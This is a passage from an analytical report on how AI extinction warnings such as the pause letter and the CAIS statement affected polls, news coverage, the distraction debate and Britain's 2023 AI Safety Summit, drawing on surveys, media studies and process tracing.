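YouGov came closest to testing this, using the pause letter. In its second poll of April 2023, it split 1,000 people into three groups and asked whether they supported a six-month pause. The first group got only the question, and 58 percent were in favour. The second was also told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause, and 61 percent were in favour. The third was told about both the letter and people who opposed it, and 60 percent were in favour. With about 333 people in each group, the standard error of a difference is nearly 4 points, so hearing about the signatories may have added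 a few points of support or none.

The first YouGov poll, a few days earlier, had also mentioned the letter, and its total was 69 percent. Although both polls mentioned the 1,000 leaders, their results differed by more than those of any two of the three groups in the second poll. Anyone who compared the 69 percent from the first poll with the 58 percent from the second would have attributed the 11-point difference to the signatories.

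Rethink Priorities softened the wording further that month. Its version referred to "some" technology leaders and briefly explained why others disagreed. It estimated that 51 percent were in support and 25 percent were opposed. This may mean that a strong endorsement raises support, but another 20 percent took a neutral position, and the sample and method also differed.

Polls like these can measure only the added effect of a reminder, which is a reason to expect small differences. The pause letter had been in the news for over a week when YouGov split its sample, so the group that got only the question included many people who already knew that famous people wanted a pause.

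Asking people directly what influenced them does not help much, because they often misjudge it. *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI* (Wodecki, 2023) reports a six-country survey by the company Sortlist, in which 25 percent said they trusted the pause letter more because Elon Musk had signed it. That figure is of little use without the number who trusted the letter less because of Musk.

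The most discouraging result for the organisers comes from AI Impacts. In its main poll, the appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments at raising people's estimates, worse even than the passage about music. A reader suggested a good explanation. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own estimates, given just before, had a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11, so most of them would have found the experts' number reassuring. The extinction statement avoids this problem because it contains no number. Journalists who add one, such as the 10 percent in headlines about the September 2026 warnings, may reintroduce the problem for some readers.

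Messages about expert agreement can also increase support for AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* describes two experiments in which people read that scientists agree about AI that benefits society. The message made them think that more scientists agreed, which went with more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these in turn went with more support for AI research. The effect on support was indirect. Climate researchers have tested messages about scientific agreement much more thoroughly. They found that the messages correct people's idea of what scientists think far more than they increase worry, and do not directly raise support for public action. If messages about AI work similarly, they would serve the Center for AI Safety's modest aim of creating common knowledge better than they would change public opinion.

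Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, used the right design for this question, randomly varying both the message and the person delivering it in a representative American survey. But they tested messages about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, and it is unclear whether people would respond to a warning of extinction in the same way. A dry statement from a scientist may be enough to convince people that an algorithm is biased, because they have heard of biased algorithms before, but it may not be enough for a less familiar risk such as extinction.

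None of these researchers measured whether a warning made people readier to speak, which is what Max Tegmark said he wanted. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities looked for hidden beliefs by asking people to guess what other Americans thought. On average, they guessed that 18 percent considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, but only 9 percent said they held that view themselves. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether some people were hiding their fears from the pollster, as Tegmark's talk of pent-up anxiety would suggest, or whether people overestimate how frightened others are. If they overestimate it, few of them were keeping quiet because they felt alone.

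### From a survey to a country

Even a sound experiment may exaggerate what a warning does outside it, for several reasons.

A survey company pays participants to read an article to the end, whereas most people who came across the extinction statement saw only a headline among others. The Harvard audience gave Soares an hour, and almost nobody spends that long on a signed statement.

Participants can also guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and asking them whether their views have changed makes this problem worse. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79 percent then said they had become more concerned. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how much of this reported increase was politeness.

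In most of these studies, participants were given no counterarguments. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments under its arguments, estimates of the risk fell overall. The public usually gets both sides. For example, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors published their reply to the pause letter within two days. Some listeners also raise their own objections. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators" and some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China.

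Researchers usually question people minutes after they read or hear the message. The Observatory did not measure how long its observed effects lasted, but noted that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research.

A warning's effect on national opinion also depends on how many people see it. If a warning raises the share of its readers who are concerned by 10 percentage points, and a fifth of the public reads it, the national share rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If half of the effect fades, 1 point remains.

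Most polls are too small to detect a 2-point rise in concern after a warning. If about 45 percent of people are concerned, the difference between two polls of 1,000 people, one before the warning and one after, has a standard error of 2.2 points, or nearly 3 after allowing for weighting. For a 2-point rise to be twice the standard error, each poll would need more than 8,000 people, and even then there would be only an even chance of detecting it. The fall in YouGov's series during 2023 is therefore compatible with the extinction statement having been quite persuasive to everyone who read it.

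Between December 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who listed AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by 10 points in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. For a single warning that reached a fifth of the public to have caused that rise, half of those people would have had to add AI to their lists and keep it there until the next survey. In the Observatory's tests of April 2023, 52 percent of people added AI to their list or moved it up after The Economist's item. But that figure includes people who had already listed AI, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted.

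Experiments can also understate the effect of warnings. A person may see the same warning twenty times in a month, while an experiment shows it once. By 2026 most participants in any control group had probably heard that AI might end humanity, so an experiment run now would understate the effect of the first warnings on people who had never heard the idea. The Harvard newcomers changed their views more than the other participants, as expected if the first hearing matters most. But people who follow AI news closely are also the most likely to see a warning, and they have the least to learn from it.

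The calculation is very different for small professional groups. Nearly every reporter on the AI beat, and most officials working on AI policy, must have read the extinction statement within days, so a 10-point shift among readers would shift the whole group by almost as much. Persuading a handful of advisers can also be enough to change a minister's position. Nobody has run a persuasion experiment on officials or editors, so evidence about them has to come from what they published and decided.

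## News coverage and the charge of distraction

News articles on AI and extinction could be counted week by week, but nobody appears to have published such a count for the pause letter and extinction statement of 2023, the superintelligence statement, or the September 2026 warnings, so the size of the four peaks in coverage is unknown. The available evidence is one cumulative count from June 2023, some data on Google searches, and several studies in which researchers sorted large collections of AI news by subject.

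### Counting the stories

On 8 June 2023, nine days after the extinction statement, Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for articles that contained "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence" (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers.

The yearly numbers began to climb around 2017, well before ChatGPT, and British newspapers had already been reporting the idea for years. In 2012 some tabloids nicknamed a new Cambridge research centre on existential risk the "centre for Terminator studies". In 2014 The Independent ran a warning about highly intelligent machines by four scientists, including Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. So the statements did not introduce the press to the subject. However, Nerlich thought that talk of existential risk exploded in 2023 and that it had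 become a major talking point by the end of May. That fits what the organisers hoped for, but a running total can't show how much of the increase followed each of GPT-4, Hinton's resignation and the statement.

Her search terms also affect the count. The extinction statement does not contain the phrase "existential risk", so her search would miss an article that quoted the statement in full but never used the phrase. A search for "extinction" would find that article, but also stories about conservationists using AI to protect endangered animals. Neither search would find most of the early reports on the pause letter, whose main text uses neither term. Any comparison of the two 2023 statements by article count is therefore biased towards the extinction statement.

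Two other problems affect all such counts. News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, and a database may count each copy. The number of articles about extinction can also rise just because there is more news about AI. If 20 of 1,000 AI articles mention extinction one month and 60 of 3,000 do a year later, the count has tripled but the share is still 2 percent. The organisers' claim that they made extinction a normal subject is true only if the share rose.

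Google searches give a rough idea of how quickly interest faded. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, examined searches from January 2022 to late 2023 and found that interest in existential risk from AI rose fast in the spring of 2023. He attributed the rise largely to GPT-4, followed by the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. By the time he wrote, interest was falling back towards its earlier level. He treated the spring as a single period of intense coverage. The five events fell within eleven weeks, so their effects would be hard to separate.

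The September 2026 warnings stayed in the news for at least two weeks. On 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, ABC and NBC both led their evening news with the danger from AI, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that looks for liberal bias on television, and he disliked the coverage, but he had no reason to misreport which story came first. On 22 September, Linehan was still complaining in The Irish Times that the coverage gave readers too few answers, in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026).

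In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) argued that the message was old but that people were now scared enough to believe it. The polls from that autumn don't show a jump in fear, so her headline describes what editors did more accurately than what the public felt.

The 2023 extinction statement did have one lasting effect on news coverage. Reporters can still cite it to show, in one sentence and without interviewing anyone, that serious people fear extinction from AI. This is close to what the Center for AI Safety had wanted. When Coxon resigned, journalists needed to explain that his view was not unusual, and AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) did so by citing the hundreds of scientists and industry figures who had signed the statement more than three years earlier.

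### How much AI news concerned extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, give the best estimate of extinction's share of news coverage of AI harms. They started with 1.2 million English-language online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned any of 41 AI keywords. They kept only articles from national news outlets with a usable rating for political bias and dropped those they could not download, which left 42,853. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

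| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category, which includes loss of control and misaligned AI as well as extinction, accounts for only about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all the AI news in the sample. Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent of the articles on harm, nearly twice as many as all existential risks together. Extinction did not dominate AI news over the whole period, whatever effect the statements had in the spring of 2023.

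The 7.2 percent is uncertain. To check the model, two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand. They kept only categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the harms that belonged there (its recall). In some of these categories, the share of harms the model had placed correctly (its precision) was in the low to mid sixties, so over a third belonged elsewhere. Missed harms make the count too low and misplaced ones make it too high, so the true number is roughly the count multiplied by precision and divided by recall. With a precision of 63 percent and a recall of 80 percent, for example, the existential share would be 7.2 × 0.63/0.80, or about 5.7 percent.

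The sample also lacks most paywalled articles. The Financial Times and several other newspapers that officials read charge for access. In April 2023 the Financial Times ran a long article on what it called the race to "God-like AI".

Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent of articles on harm, and the least in Africa. It also got more from right-wing outlets (9.1 percent) than from left-wing ones (6.8 percent). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found similar differences in a comparison of six countries, though it sorts risks differently. Its category for failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in 21.4 percent of Israeli articles on harm and 20.0 percent of American ones. That category ranges from unreliable chatbots to the end of civilization, so the percentages are a poor measure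 of how much coverage extinction got. But Allaham and colleagues noticed that, within this category, left-wing American outlets wrote mostly about ordinary weaknesses, such as guardrails that users can easily break, while right-wing ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind.

By September 2026 the sides had apparently switched positions. *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (Graham, 2026), an opinion piece on the Fox News website, compared the television networks' AI warnings to earlier panic about global warming. In *Fox News*, a newsletter based on 20 hours of the channel's programmes, a critic of the channel described it as spending a week defending the AI industry (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Neither source is a neutral count of coverage, but the change matches the polls, in which liberals' fear of extinction rose sharply between 2023 and 2026 and conservatives' did not. It is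 unclear whether the outlets shaped their audiences' views or followed them.

Two other studies looked at how AI news changed after ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used computer-assisted analysis to sort words in news articles by the kind of situation they evoke. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The "warning" type grew most, and its share roughly tripled. Coverage of the signed statements would naturally include experts' warnings, so this growth is what one would expect if the statements had influenced the news. But the study compares the periods before and after November 2022, and many other people also gave warnings in 2023.

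*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Of these, 31 argued mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential risks, and 32 about no risk. After ChatGPT's release, the number of short-term pieces grew much faster than the number of long-term ones. The same mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and no politician wrote any. The numbers are small, and the three coders divided the articles among themselves, so there is no check on whether they would have classified the same article the same way.

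At least one Swedish newspaper, though, published both the warning and the charge of distraction before the pause letter appeared. On 18 February 2023, more than a month before the letter, Gothenburg's Göteborgs-Posten printed a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it ran a reply whose headline translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the reply, later helped write the study (a colleague coded her article).

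### Five headlines about the end of the world

The charge of distraction had become a standard objection by the summer of 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics of the pause letter had made the same case in more detail.

The charge depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then draws attention away from present harms. Both steps might be wrong. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may also have caused the talk of extinction. More hype also need not mean less attention to present harms, since companies worry a good deal about harms that could damage their brands.

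Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a simpler version of the charge, that people who hear about extinction care less about bias or job losses. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

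The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening sentences in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in subject but not in style. One group saw five items about existential threats, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

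The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
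|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

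The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point out of 5. If anything, they made people rate it as more capable of immediate harm too, whereas distraction would have had the opposite effect. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value just misses the threshold for significance. The third experiment did not reproduce this. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of 10. But the third experiment had no British participants,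 so it can't rule out a larger fall in Britain.

Rating scales are also a weak test of distraction, because people can rate every risk highly but have limited attention to divide among them. The researchers also collected rankings and asked people about a petition for responsible AI, which are closer to a real choice, but their published conclusion rests on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes said only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

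### Searches, followers and grants

Critics can accept all of this and keep most of their argument, because most of them were worried mainly about editors, foundations and ministries, not about how the public answers surveys. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

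In late 2023, Grunewald looked for such evidence by comparing policy, searches, social media and grants before and after that spring. Both sides were making confident claims at the time, and he complained that nobody was checking them. He noted that his own work was closer to that of people who worry about existential risk.

Search interest in "AI ethics" was one standard deviation higher after the surge in extinction talk than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and that surge. Interest in "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, while interest in lethal autonomous weapons fell by the same amount. Interest in most of the researchers and institutes working on present harms rose or held steady, with the AI Now Institute up by 0.9 standard deviations.

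But interest in AI was growing overall, so a rise in coverage of both subjects doesn't rule out distraction. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles on AI one month, 90 of them about present harms, and 300 in the same month a year later, 240 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 90 to 80 percent. A critic could say that without the extinction talk, the share would have stayed at 90 percent, which would have meant 270 articles about present harms.

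Grunewald tried to allow for this with a statistical model in which general interest in AI could drive searches for both extinction and present harms. He estimated how a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, and could distinguish the effect from zero for only four of them.

| Search topic | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
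|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Grunewald named copyright as the one possible exception to his finding that extinction talk had not reduced interest in present harms, and added that copyright covers far more than AI. "AI ethics" is a second, small exception in his numbers. The two increases were in interest in Bender, a critic of extinction talk, and in an organisation that campaigns against biased algorithms. Plausibly, reporters who covered the warnings called Bender for a reply, and readers then looked her up. If so, those readers were interested in the dispute, and may or may not have become interested in harms such as wrongful arrests.

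The model also works only if nothing else raised or lowered two kinds of search together, and Grunewald admitted that something probably did. A single event, such as a Senate hearing on both extinction and copyright, would violate this assumption.

His data on follower counts support the same conclusion as the searches. Several well-known critics gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before it, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan.

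The Ford Foundation increased its annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League and for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. In 2021 it gave the League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they intended to spend more than $200 million on work that largely concerned present harms.

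Grunewald's figures are good evidence that extinction talk did not quickly deprive the critics' organisations of money. They are weaker evidence against a slower effect, because foundations take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities. The figures also come from two foundations that had supported this work for years. Funders who were new to AI in 2023 and might have chosen either cause would be a better test, but the figures don't include any.

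He concluded that each piece of evidence was weak but that together they gave some reason to doubt the charge so far. He also looked at environmentalism, where one might expect worry about climate change to have crowded out worry about air pollution. The share of deaths due to dirty air has fallen over three decades, but he acknowledged that it might have fallen faster if climate change had not competed for attention.

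### Editors and ministries

The evidence on whether extinction warnings distracted editors is mixed and depends on the period. Over nearly three years, the sample collected by Allaham and colleagues has about seven articles on societal harms for every one on existential risk, so coverage of existential risk probably did not crowd out coverage of societal harms over the period as a whole. Crowding out is more plausible in particular weeks. An evening newscast has only one lead story, so when ABC and NBC led with AI on 14 September 2026, each had to move another story down.

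Coverage of extinction risk may also displace stories unrelated to AI. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, published the same day, called the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from what he considers a deadlier problem, that American regulators who are supposed to protect the public no longer function. If he is right about what gets displaced, most studies so far have made the wrong comparison, between one kind of AI story and another. Researchers could test his claim by comparing weekly coverage of AI with weekly coverage of subjects such as food inspection or workplace safety.

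Some government institutions warned about the risk of distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. It heard both the warnings and the critics and sided mostly with the critics, which suggests that talk of extinction did not dominate all of British politics.

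Grunewald found no sign of crowding out in Washington either. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". In the second half of 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and a list of topics doesn't show how many officials worked on each or for how long. Measuring that would require staffing plans and budgets from before and after the warnings, which nobody seems to have assembled. The British summit is the clearest case of a government giving existential risk more attention than present harms. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

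## Heads of government, the United Nations and the 2023 summit

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, Britain announced a global summit on AI safety. No other government did anything so large so soon afterwards, which makes the summit the best test of whether a signed statement can change policy. Because the summit was a single decision, there are no polls to compare and no control group, so any claim that the statement led to it has to rest on process tracing, the search for evidence that would exist if a given explanation were true.

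### What a trace can prove

Traces differ in strength, and researchers still use the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's names for the main kinds. In a hoop test, researchers look for something that must be there if the claim is true. If the statement caused the summit, for instance, Rishi Sunak must have known about the statement before he decided to hold the summit. Failing this test would disprove the claim, but passing it proves little, because he knew about many things that did not cause the summit. A smoking gun is a trace that would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true, such as an email of 31 May in which an official proposes a summit because of the previous day's news. Failing to find one proves little, because officials do not write everything down and governments publish only a fraction of what they write.

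Bayes' rule expresses the same idea in numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the statement caused the summit, and then reads the summit announcement, in which the government mentions the experts' warning. If the statement was the cause, the chance that officials would mention it is very high, say 95 percent. If it was not, they would still have had good reason to mention it, so the chance might be 75 percent. The ratio of these chances is 1.27, which raises the reader's estimate to only 56 percent. The imagined email might have a 20 percent chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. Finding it would raise the same reader's estimate from 50 percent to 95 percent, and not finding it would lower the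 estimate to 45 percent.

These probabilities are invented to show the method, which works equally well for smaller claims, such as the claim that the statement affected only the summit's timing or agenda.

### Before the statement

British politicians had discussed both an AI summit and extinction years before 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Its members wanted to discuss ethics, and thought the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, raised extinction at the UN General Assembly in 2019, when he asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" sent to cull the human race. Neither the committee's suggestion nor Johnson's speech led to any policy at the time, so something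 must have changed by 2023, though it could have been ChatGPT as easily as a public letter.

At the end of March 2023, within days of the pause letter, Sunak's ministers published a white paper on AI in which they said it was too early to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The letter had a clearer effect in Parliament than in Downing Street. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it in a debate on data protection, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe.

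In April the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its stated purposes were "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of reliable models, which are the aims of a country that wants its own AI industry. TIME reported that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design it that spring on the model of Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce. The pause letter probably didn't prompt the taskforce, because officials would have had only a few weeks to conceive and fund it, and would likely have written more about danger and less about adoption.

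On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The joint communiqué listed existential threats among the risks discussed and covered much of what later went into the summit, though nobody mentioned a summit in public at the time. According to the UK government, Sunak told the executives that AI safety would increasingly be an international matter and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. They talked about voluntary safety measures and ways for countries to collaborate. By then the taskforce's job had grown to include advancing "approaches to AI safety".

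### Three accounts of one meeting

In 2026, Sunak told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the summit came out of his meeting with the three executives (*AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons). He said they had told him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and carried new risks that would arrive during his time in office. The next day he told his team, "We need to do something about this," and proposed a dedicated forum for world leaders. He wanted the companies to take part because they, not governments, had built the technology. He did not mention the extinction statement in this account. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also traces Britain's AI institute to that meeting.

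If Sunak is right, he made the decision to hold a summit about five days before the statement came out, on about 25 May, so the statement's publication could not have caused the summit.

His memory is not perfect, though. He placed his plans in "early '23", and thought the three executives had appeared together before Congress, when, of the three, only Altman had testified at that month's Senate hearing. He now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, and his story flatters Anthropic's chief executive. It also flatters him, since it shows a leader acting on his own judgment rather than on a headline. But he had no obvious reason to hide the statement's influence, since he had quoted it in full in a major speech.

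Ritchie and colleagues, citing reporting from 2024, give a slightly different account, in which the executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. That would mean the idea came from the companies.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a third version, from two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November. TIME dates the meeting to about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave on 12 June, so this must be the meeting of 24 May, when only a small circle could have read the declaration.

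The two informants may have merged this meeting with a later conversation, or Sunak may have had advance notice of the statement. The Center for AI Safety must have collected the executives' signatures before 30 May, and an executive or an adviser could have told Downing Street what was coming. The statement might then have influenced Sunak before it was public, though hardly in the way its organisers describe, because headlines and a shift in public discussion would have played no part. A dated briefing note for the meeting would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published one.

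The three accounts disagree about whose idea the summit was, but they all date the idea to within a day or so of 24 May. Someone who, after reading the announcement, saw a 56 percent chance that the statement triggered the summit should therefore lower that estimate considerably. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Sunak would tell this story if the statement had been the trigger, and a 50 percent chance if the meeting had been. The odds then fall from 1.27 to about 0.25, and the probability falls to 20 percent. A reader who puts less trust in a politician's memory would arrive at a somewhat higher probability.

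### From the statement to the announcement

Sunak shared the extinction statement on Twitter when it came out. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that he also spoke to broadcasters. Asked what he would do, he said he had already met AI executives the week before to discuss "guardrails" and raised AI with the other G7 leaders in Japan, and that he would raise it with President Biden in Washington the following week. He wanted people worried by reports of an existential risk "to be reassured".

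This is how a politician talks when a news story breaks about something he is already working on. Sunak's White House visit may also explain the timing. He announced the summit on the day of the visit, and prime ministers like to have something to announce on such trips. He later described Biden's support and his promise to send the vice president as "very helpful".

Outsiders drew the opposite conclusion at once. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, published on the day of the announcement, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. Like anyone outside government, he could judge only from the order of public events. Readers who knew only about the statement and the announcement would naturally have connected them.

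The statement could still have helped Sunak persuade others to support the summit. He told Smith that people inside the British government were nervous about staging a summit on a new subject within six months, and compared them to the civil servants in the comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, who call a plan "brave" when they think it unwise. A front-page warning from hundreds of scientists would have helped him answer these doubts, and helped his advisers when they toured foreign capitals to recruit guests. This explanation fits the dates, unlike the larger claim, but no document or participant's account confirms that anyone used the statement this way.

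### The turn towards extreme risk

The statement more plausibly influenced what the British government did between June and November. On 12 June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about risks, including "the most extreme risks of all", TIME reported. He also announced that the three companies had promised his government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research.

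That same month the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quotes Sunak on the duty to make sure AI "develops safely and responsibly". Hogarth had signed the pause letter, and in April he had written the Financial Times article about the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce had begun as a fund for spreading AI across the British economy, but its purpose changed within five months. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its job became to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

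The communiqué of 24 May shows that this change had begun before the extinction statement, but most of it came afterwards. Hogarth's appointment suggests that the list of signatories could also have influence, separate from the text, by showing governments which experts took extreme risks seriously. His article would already have identified him as one of them, so even in his case the signature may have added little.

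In October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak wanted the nations at the summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". A week later, on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full at the Royal Society, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said people did not need to lose sleep over the risk now, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued for acting anyway, because leaders have a responsibility to listen when "so many of the biggest developers" of a technology warn about it.

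This is the best evidence in the British record that the identity of the signatories mattered. It is less useful for isolating the statement's effect, because the three most important developers on the list had given Sunak the same warning in person. He probably learned nothing new from the statement, but it let him quote the same people on the record. He could hardly have justified a policy by asking the public to trust a private conversation.

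The table separates what was already under way from what the statement may have added.

| Decision | Already in place by 30 May 2023 | What the extinction statement may have added |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million taskforce, April | All of it | Nothing |
| Summit, announced 7 June | The idea, according to all three accounts of the meeting | An answer to doubters, and perhaps an earlier announcement |
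| Taskforce's turn to safety, June to September | A public promise to work on safety | Urgency |
| Emphasis on extreme risk, autumn | Existential threats in the communiqué | Words that Sunak could quote, and cover for saying them |
| AI Safety Institute, announced 26 October | The taskforce and its money | Public justification |

### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. Some British Conservatives had opposed inviting China. Sunak recalled that leaving China out would have been easiest, but he thought an agreement on AI needed to include the other country building it.

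The declaration's signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Sunak had lobbied for the word "catastrophic". They also wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does not do what people want. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration. Sunak was blunter when he arrived for the second day, telling reporters that AI "may pose risks on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

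*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the month before the summit, gives criteria for judging it that could not have been fitted to the outcome. The summit would be adequate if governments acknowledged a risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit the scaling-up of AI, and insufficient if they endorsed only voluntary measures that did not address extinction. By that standard Bletchley was much closer to insufficient, because governments acknowledged a risk of catastrophe but not of extinction, and agreed to no limits.

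The summit produced commitments that people could later check. TIME reported that nine companies agreed to let government institutes test their models before release. The governments commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI and agreed to meet again. Sunak relaunched the taskforce as the AI Safety Institute. Its remit ran from bias and misinformation to humanity "losing control of AI completely", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

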